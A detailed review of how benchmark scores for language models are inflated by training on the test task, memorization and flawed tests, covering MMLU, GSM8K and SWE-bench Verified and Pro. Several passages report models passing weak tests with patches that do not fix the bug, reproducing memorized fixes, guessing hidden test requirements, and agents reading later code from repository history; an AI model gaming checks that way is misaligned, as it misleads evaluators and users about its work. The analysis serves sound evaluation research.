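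In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training, except training on the benchmark's own items, which everyone agrees is wrong. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The gain is task fitting as long as it carries over to unseen questions.

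Developers train language models on the test task in several ways. Qwen 1.5's developers included examples of instructions and good responses in the pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams tried different mixtures of text and compared the benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps only the top tenth of the text.

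### The lead of the newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the recent progress on MMLU and GSM8K came from training on the test task. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. A *base model* has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to act as a chat assistant.

Models trained with more computation usually score higher, so a fair comparison has to account for training compute. The researchers estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Training Llama 3 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³.

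They then fitted this equation to the scores:

**accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + error**

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU, and C is the training compute. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, and then rises linearly with log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same compute. The researchers chose that date because developers began to mention training on the test task in their technical reports around then. Moving the date by a few months made little difference.

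The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. In the study's first version, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found leads of 7 and 17 points among 53 models.

The researchers next gave every model the same *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on a smaller dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' estimated lead was half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Many older models improved a great deal, some of them from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar questions.

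After fine-tuning, compute still explained 99 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores and 96 per cent in GSM8K scores, so fine-tuning did not close the gap simply by pushing all the models to the same score. The remaining difference on GSM8K is considerably uncertain, however. Its estimated standard error in the 2024 version was 3.2 points, so newer models could still be about 6 points better or worse. For MMLU the margin was about 2 points.

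To check whether training on the test task could create such a lead by itself, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when both groups then received the full training on the test task.

Newer models might also have memorized MMLU's answers from the web. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In their standard form, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The newer models had no significant lead in this form. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorized MMLU answers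 would not have helped with these questions, but practice at choosing a letter would.

Conversely, when the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more. This experiment doesn't cover GSM8K, where a model has to work out a number, so the evidence that models hadn't memorized the answers is weaker for that benchmark.

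Practice may not explain all of the newer models' lead on harder tests either. The 2024 version includes five more benchmarks, and the newer models led on all of them. After the same fine-tuning, the lead vanished on two and shrank by 40 per cent on a third. It shrank by only 19 per cent on MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by 33 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH. The researchers hadn't adapted the practice questions to these tests, so the remaining lead could be due to real progress or to more suitable practice in the newer models' earlier training.

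### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On many benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, and accuracy begins to rise quickly only above a certain size. Researchers call abilities that appear this way *emergent*. If emergence is a property of the models themselves, developers cannot test smaller models to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

In the equation above, the threshold c marks the point of emergence. For MMLU, the older models had a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train a model with 7 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, the threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower and within reach of a model with 410 million parameters. Scores also became easier to predict, with a linear fit of accuracy to log compute explaining 63 per cent of the variation before this training and 95 per cent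 afterwards.

Other researchers had suggested that emergence comes from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, a smoother metric that takes into account the probability a model gives to each option. MMLU performance still improved abruptly, so the choice of metric can't be the whole explanation.

Much of the sudden improvement on MMLU therefore probably came from being able to handle the format. Large models had picked this up from general text, and smaller ones could learn it with a little training. The 2024 version adds that emergence may still be real for a fixed set of training data and a fixed scoring method.

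### Giving every model the same practice

The 1968 Olympics took place at high altitude in Mexico City, which gave an advantage to runners who had trained at altitude. The organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose likewise letting every model train on a benchmark's task, since outsiders can rarely find out what a model trained on.

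In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 tuned models. They then compared the rankings.

They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76 per cent of the time on average without practice, and 88 per cent with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

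Fine-tuning might have made the rankings more alike without revealing anything about the models. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked the models by how well they predicted recent text before fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning had uncovered differences that already existed. But they excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their commercial models, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the strongest models.

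The choice of practice questions also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A ranking of models after practice may therefore partly reflect how well the practice questions suited each model.

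Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first learns the expected form of an answer from that question. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common answer to that question. Without the first step, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses on a hospital benchmark, because a model that always gives the same answer is always rewarded.

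This method trains on the benchmark's own questions, though without their answers, so it could lead to item fitting. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training on half of the competition problems and testing on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that various teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the teams' published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models had been trained on the test task, the difference almost disappeared. But one version, which had been trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead, so that training evidently did more than familiarize the model with the test.

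### When the gain is real

Suppose a company answers children's math word problems for their parents and will use a model without training it further. If a newer model solves 19 more problems in every hundred, the company should buy it, whether the improvement came from a better design or from 600,000 practice problems. The company can treat the score as a sample of the work it needs done. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing models without extra training when the question is whether they are ready to use.

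A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own problems should compare the candidates after fine-tuning. An older model may catch up cheaply, so the newer model's 19-point lead is a poor reason to pay more for it. Similarly, a coach choosing a runner for a race in Mexico City next week should pick one who has already trained at altitude, but might choose differently with a year to prepare.

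Untreated scores can badly mislead someone comparing methods. Among three model families that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly the best, and every Pythia model did no better than guessing. After all three families received the same practice, they had similar accuracy for their compute. A researcher relying on the original scores might have copied a feature of Qwen's design that had nothing to do with its lead. Measured by the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute, progress since November 2023 shrank after the practice to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

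Training on the test task is more likely to be harmless for GSM8K than for MMLU, because some people do want word problems solved, but few need a model to choose among four lettered answers. Most people read an MMLU score as a sign of how much a model knows. Nearly all of the newer models' 7-point lead may be useless to someone who asks questions without listing the options, even if the lead carries over perfectly to new multiple-choice questions. If so, training has widened the task gap.

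### Does a model that has practised still reason?

People often use GSM8K to test reasoning, but Nwadike and colleagues object that practice can defeat this purpose. A model that has seen three problems of a given kind may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern, much like "muscle memory". They offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

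They use "reasoning" to mean a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the earlier steps produced. Someone who has memorized the seven times table doesn't reason in this sense when multiplying seven by eight, but the answer is just as good. The company with the word problems has no reason to mind a model that answers this way either. If customers keep sending the same kinds of problem, the 10,001st correct answer is as useful to them as the fourth.

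The objection matters when the problems change. A customer might send a problem that includes an irrelevant number or combines steps in an order the model never saw in training. A model that relies on familiar patterns could fail there despite a high score on fresh GSM8K items. The company can check by collecting such problems and testing the model on them, which is more informative than arguing about whether the model really reasons.

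GSM8K scores only the final number, so a model can get full marks with a faulty explanation. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the written steps are valid and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. A tutoring company needs at least the first check if children are supposed to learn from the model's working.

The objection is strongest against people who use GSM8K to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar problems in science or planning, but Wang and Heckel's results complicate it. Their base model caught up with most of the fine-tuned versions after training on just one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. Much of the gain therefore probably came from making better use of an ability the model already had. It is still unclear whether that ability was reasoning, since the base model was built for mathematics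 and may have been trained on thousands of similar problems earlier.

### The cost to untested work

A developer who spends more effort on a tested task may spend less on others. The economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If working on one task makes it harder to work on another, a stronger reward for the measured task leads the employee to put less effort into the rest.

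A small example in the same spirit shows how this works. A developer puts effort *t* into solving word problems, which a benchmark measures, and effort *u* into explaining the solutions, which no benchmark measures. Satisfied customers bring in 6 for each unit of either. A higher benchmark score brings in an extra *b* for each unit of *t*. The developer's profit is

**(6 + b)·t + 6·u − ½t² − ½u² − ½·t·u**

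The last term raises the cost of each task as the developer does more of the other, because both use the same staff and computers. Profit is highest when slightly more effort on either task would no longer increase it. This gives the conditions 6 + b = t + ½u and 6 = u + ½t, so t = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3.

| Extra reward for the score (b) | Effort on problems (t) | Effort on explanations (u) | Worth to users if both count equally | Worth if explanations count three times as much |
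|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The model solves more problems as *b* rises, and it would do so on fresh items too, since no test items have leaked. It gains two units on problems for each unit it loses on explanations, so users lose only if they value a unit of explanations more than twice as much as a unit of problems. If the two tasks didn't compete and the last term were zero, *u* would stay at 6 whatever the reward.

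Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for what can be measured, or even to pay a fixed wage. The people who run a benchmark can't weaken the reward for a high score, because customers and investors set that reward. Those who run the benchmark can only change what it tests and how much they reveal about it in advance.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice. In its setup, an evaluator announces how the test will work, a developer chooses which model to build, and the evaluator then scores that model. Neither side knows every task that matters to society. The score on a task is the model's true average over all questions of that kind, so memorizing particular items cannot raise it.

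A fixed, published set of tasks that leaves some tasks out provably cannot guarantee the best result for society. In the proof, one model is not the best on the published tasks but is the best on an omitted task that matters more than all the others together. The developer will still build the model that does best on the published tasks. Keeping the test items secret doesn't help, because the developer responds to the choice of tasks.

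The theorem proves that a loss is possible, but not that any actual benchmark causes a large one. If the omitted tasks require the same abilities as the published ones, the loss may be small or zero.

Truong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator choose a task at random after the developer has committed to a model. The developer's best strategy is then to prepare for every task that might come up. If its guess about the test matches the mix of tasks that society cares about, it will build the best model for society. Otherwise the loss is at most 4·B·TV, where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any one task, and TV is the share of weight that would have to move between tasks to turn the developer's guess into society's mix. The loss can never exceed B, so this guarantee is useful only if TV is less than a quarter.

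Repeating the test reveals which tasks the evaluator tends to use. With 400 possible tasks and eight drawn in each round, the corresponding guarantee is useless after 17 rounds. Truong and colleagues propose continually adding tasks where users report failures. In their simulation, based on MMLU Pro scores, the loss kept growing without these corrections but peaked and then fell with them. Private tests are also hard for outsiders to audit, and a score based on a few random tasks is noisy.

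The simulation gives every model a fixed capacity to divide among eight skills, so the trade-off between skills is an assumption rather than a finding. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that actual trade-offs may often be milder. After equal practice, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in their models' scores, so a model that did better on one task usually did better on the others.

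They also mention that training a model to follow instructions does involve a trade-off. It tends to raise benchmark scores but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Few users would notice that loss, and a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would miss it too.

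## Repository bug fixes: the problems and their tests

SWE-bench uses problems that users reported in widely used programs. Almost every company that writes software has bugs to fix, so these problems are closer to work that people want done than MMLU's multiple-choice questions are.

### From a bug report to a mark

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes its problems from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an *issue*, a written report. A developer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the people who run the project merge it if they approve.

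The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 problems.

In one item, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this report and the code from before the fix, and answers with a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The *fail-to-pass* tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, check here that the function handles the expression correctly. The *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed both before and after, check that the patch hasn't broken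 anything else. The item counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

The issues average 195 words and the projects average 438,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2 per cent of the issues.

### The 500 items of SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an item about a setting that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored. To pass, a model had to make the library issue a warning with the exact wording its developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

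OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers rated each item for unclear instructions and for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68 per cent of the items. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest of the 500 at random.

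GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of the new set, compared with 16 per cent of the original. The new set has more easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible ones.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a later benchmark built on the same items, counts them by project:

| Project | Purpose | Items | Share, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 231 | 46.2 |
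| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 75 | 15.0 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 44 | 8.8 |
| Matplotlib | charts | 34 | 6.8 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 32 | 6.4 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 22 | 4.4 |
| xarray | labelled data tables | 22 | 4.4 |
| pytest | software testing | 19 | 3.8 |
| Pylint | code checking | 10 | 2.0 |
| Requests | web requests | 8 | 1.6 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 2 | 0.4 |
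| Flask | websites | 1 | 0.2 |

People took SWE-bench Verified for the task itself because its bugs come from real projects and each project's own tests decide whether a repair works. In their review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that a model receives what a maintainer of the project would see. They also defend the items whose issue text suggests a fix, which other researchers had criticized for leaking the solution. Real bug reports often contain such suggestions, so removing them would make the benchmark less like the actual work.

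However, the items are a fair sample of a rather narrow kind of work. The median fix adds four lines and removes two, and developers estimated that 91 per cent of the items would take less than an hour. Brand and Denain attribute this partly to how the items were selected. Pull requests with tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the screening then removed the kind of vague request engineers often receive. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

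The score also depends heavily on Django. Solving 10 percentage points more of the Django items raises a model's overall score by 4.6 points, while the same improvement on the Requests items raises it by 0.16. Someone who maintains Django can treat the score as a result on a sample of future repairs, but for a company with private code in another language, it is only indirect evidence of how well the model would repair that code.

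### Training on other bugs

A developer can train for this benchmark without using its problems, because GitHub has millions of other pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 of them from 37 other projects as training data, but two models fine-tuned on them solved less than 1 per cent of the benchmark. The data contained only finished fixes, so the models couldn't learn from it how to search a project, run its code or correct a failed attempt.

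In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 issues from 11 Python projects outside SWE-bench and spent about 200 hours setting up working installations. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the problems, kept 491 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder on them. The 32-billion-parameter version's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent.

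This gain carried over to projects that the new training data didn't include. Qwen may have seen some of the benchmark's fixes in its earlier training, but it would already have seen them when it got its lower score before the fine-tuning, so memory alone doesn't explain the gain. At most, the model may have become better at using what it remembered.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to work inside a *scaffold*, the program that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 items, the Qwen model before fine-tuning solved 3 per cent in a scaffold that let it choose its own steps and 19 per cent in one that prescribed them. Fine-tuning raised the score in the first scaffold to 15.3 per cent. In the second, training on the model's own successful attempts raised the score only to 19.7 per cent.

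Practice in a scaffold resembles the practice with lettered answers that raised MMLU scores, but here the skill is useful because commercial coding assistants also run models in scaffolds. A customer whose product uses a different scaffold may still gain less than the score suggests.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made bugs instead of collecting them. They broke working projects, for example by having a language model rewrite a function, by deleting a condition, or by undoing an old fix. If one of the project's tests then failed, they kept the bug, and a language model could write a report of it. This produced about 50,000 bugs in 128 projects, none of them in SWE-bench. It cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Fine-tuned on 5,016 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench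 Verified, a gain of 33.4 points.

The researchers also trained a smaller model on each kind of bug separately. It solved 9.2 per cent of Verified after training on undone fixes, 8.8 per cent after training on rewritten functions and 8.6 per cent after training on mechanical changes such as deleted conditions. The differences between these three results are well within the margins of error. The model did clearly worse, at 5.7 per cent, only after training on bugs that a language model had inserted on request. Artificial bugs in other projects can't teach a model the published fixes for Django, so these gains are good evidence of task fitting.

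Yang and colleagues also report that a model can be tuned to one project with only a small loss on others. Tuning a model to Django would help Django's maintainers, but it would raise the overall score by more than most other users gained. Later training sets cover far more projects, which makes narrow tuning less likely. *SWE-Dev* (2025) has 38,000 tasks from 4,413 projects, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a collection that starts from 6 million pull requests in 23,000 projects.

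The evidence that gains carry over to other projects is limited to Python, the only programming language in SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Verified. To test other languages, Yang and colleagues assembled SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine of them.

### Remembered fixes

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' performance on issues from before and after the start of that year, looking for signs that the models had memorized the published fixes. Given the files it needed to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.9 per cent of the older issues and 4.2 per cent of the newer ones. With so few successes, the comparison was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from memory.

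OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provided much stronger evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item for up to 15 turns, to try to draw out details they could have picked up only in training. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some items. For example, Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini produced a complete fix when given only an item's identification number.

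GPT-5 had the correct fixes while it questioned the models, so it might have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. It didn't report how many items each model remembered. The test therefore shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django setting that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting may have been added around version 4.1, which is correct. If memory accounted for all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to the overall score through these items alone.

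Agents have also sometimes found information in a project's stored history about later versions of the code, as the US standards agency NIST reported in 2025.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI also audited 138 items that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 items:

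- In about 49 items, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test for Pylint imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In about 26 items, the tests checked for things that the issue didn't request. One SymPy fix resolved three issues at once. The model sees only one of them, but has to pass the tests for all three.
- The other 7 or so had various other problems.

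OpenAI chose items that a model often failed, so 59.4 per cent is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed items are 16.4 per cent of the 500. The 362 items OpenAI did not choose may contain flaws too, especially tests so weak that they accept bad repairs, which a search among failures would tend to miss.

Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent in June 2025. They found 85 items that none of the five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. They applied the same rate to all 85 items, which gave about 6 per cent of the benchmark, and then also to items that only one or two systems had solved, which gave 10 per cent. They had judged strictly to find an upper limit, but the number of flawed items OpenAI found exceeds it. OpenAI's figure is probably better because it rests on more items and many more reviewers. Epoch AI's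 page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates it "Flawed" but still quotes the earlier estimate.

Researchers building SWE-Proof found some of the same flaws in a different way. They tried to write a formal specification of what each repair had to do, without revealing more than the issue did. This was impossible for 11 to 37 of the 500 items, depending on the specification language, because the hidden tests required something the issue didn't reveal. In one scikit-learn item, the issue proposes capping a threshold at one, but the test requires it to be infinite. The count is lower than OpenAI's, but it includes only items for which no wording based on the issue would have been enough.

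A flawed test makes a remembered fix more valuable. If a test accepts only one function name, a model that remembers the name passes, but one that repairs the bug using another name fails. A model that solved every sound item and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9 per cent, so a developer could gain little more by making a model better at repairing bugs.

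OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement and stopped reporting scores on it. This is reasonable for the last few points, such as the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months, but it would be wrong for the whole period since 2024, when GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent. The flawed items could account for at most 16 of the 48 points gained since then. Memorization may have contributed to the other 32, but the experiments with SWE-Gym and SWE-smith make it unlikely that it explains most of them.

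### Newly reported bugs

The most direct way to measure the item gap is to test models on issues that users reported after the models' training ended. Jimenez and colleagues suggested this from the start, since anyone can repeat their collection process on new pull requests. The projects SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do this.

A lower score on new issues is not enough to show item fitting, because the new issues may be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures probably were. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and repairs 80 per cent of bugs that take less than an hour to fix and 45 per cent of longer ones. It would score 77 per cent on Verified, where 91 per cent of the items take less than an hour, and 72 per cent on a set with the original SWE-bench's mix, where 78 per cent do.

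The mix of projects changes too. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) lists 57 issues from Pylint and 2 from SymPy in its collection, while Verified has 10 from Pylint and 75 from SymPy. A model that is unusually good at symbolic mathematics would therefore lose points on the new set for reasons unrelated to memorization.

Pan and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They found that models consistently scored lower on SWE-Gym's issues than on SWE-bench's, and suggested that developers might have overfitted their models and scaffolds to SWE-bench, or that SWE-Gym's projects might be harder. The average fix changes 70 lines in SWE-Gym and 33 in SWE-bench, so difficulty probably explains at least part of the difference in scores.

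A fairer comparison would use old and new issues from the same projects, with fixes of similar size. The new issues could still be harder in some way that the size of the fix doesn't capture, so it helps to include models trained before the old fixes were published. Those models should also do worse on the new issues if the new issues are harder, whereas any extra drop caused by memory should appear only in models that could have seen the old fixes. Few useful models are old enough for this test on Verified, since half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, but it would work for a benchmark with more recent issues.

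### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from other projects. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Pro's tasks are much larger. SWE-Proof compares its 266 Python tasks with Verified:

| Average per task | Verified | Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed by the original fix | 14.3 | 145.5 |
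| Files changed | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Median length of the instructions, in characters | 1,185 | 1,226 |

The fix is ten times as long, but the instructions are about the same length, so they may leave out more of what the tests check. In 16 of the 266 tasks, the original change only renamed or moved code, and the deciding test checks for something like a new name or location. Such a test is fair only if the instructions specify which name to use.

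The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

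As in Verified, many tests required details that the instructions didn't give. Some instructions pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1 per cent.

The best score is higher than a model could reach by solving only the sound tasks:

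| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks solved at a score of 80.3 per cent | 587 | 587 |
| Solved tasks that must be broken, at least | 56 | 105 |

Even if the leading model solved every sound task, it must also have passed between 56 and 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain many of these, since the engineers' figure of 9.4 per cent is about 69 tasks. The model may also have inferred the required names from the project's conventions or memorized them. Correctly guessing what a hidden test requires raises the benchmark score, but it usually doesn't help someone who only wants the feature to work.

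Broken tasks still can't explain the whole improvement. By the engineers' count, they make up 34 per cent of the benchmark, so they can account for at most 34 of the 57 points gained. At least 23 points came from tasks that the audit didn't fault. The best model's success rate on those tasks must have risen from at most 35 per cent to at least 70. Without testing on new tasks, nobody can tell how much of this rise would carry over to them.

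OpenAI traces the flaws to the pull requests the problems come from. Developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the people who run the project, so they have no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution. Using real pull requests therefore makes the problems realistic but makes their tests unreliable for scoring someone else's fix.

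OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new problems for testing models, which should produce clearer instructions and fairer tests. But these problems would no longer come directly from users' bug reports, so the developers would need separate evidence that the problems resemble the work users want done.

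## Repository bug fixes compared with what developers ask for and accept

A project's maintainers may reject a fix that passes all the tests. SWE-bench then has a scoring gap, because it gives full marks to code they don't want. It may also have a task gap, because developers often ask coding models for work other than bug fixes, or describe the work in less detail than a GitHub bug report does.

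### What maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 items.

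The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a main reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR also included 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. They thought the average human patch was about 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

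METR treated 68 per cent as the practical maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the score from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 34.9 points below without the adjustment. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58 per cent of the items, and that maintainers accepted their patches on roughly 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

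The unadjusted figure is the one to use for how many patches a maintainer would merge as they stand, while the adjusted figure compares the models with human contributors. The adjusted figure's standard error is too small because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68 per cent acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 of those patches, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 29 points.

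The maintainers rejected some patches that passed every test but didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project, and others worked but were long-winded, ignored the project's conventions, or had other quality problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 then did better on the tests, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Claude models.

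The size of the scoring gap therefore depends on the user. A company that will maintain the code for years has good reason to care about its quality, while someone who needs a program to work once may not. But taste doesn't fully explain the gap. When METR counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, the models' scores still fell by roughly half.

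### Whether the gap is growing

The scoring gap weakens the argument about training only if it grows as scores rise, and the evidence that it does is less clear. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap seemed to be shrinking.

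The gap between patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers accept would grow somewhat as scores rise, even if the models' patches became no worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 40 per cent of the patches that pass. If a model's score rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the share of accepted patches rises from 12 to 24 per cent, and the gap grows from 18 points to 36. Training would still have doubled the number of useful patches, but users would benefit from only 12 of the 30 points gained.

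METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

The review conditions may also have affected the results. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. But they were lenient with the models in overlooking missing tests that a project would normally require.

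### One wrongly rejected item in 27

To calculate its results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 items, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one item. This may seem to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found many items whose tests could reject a correct repair.

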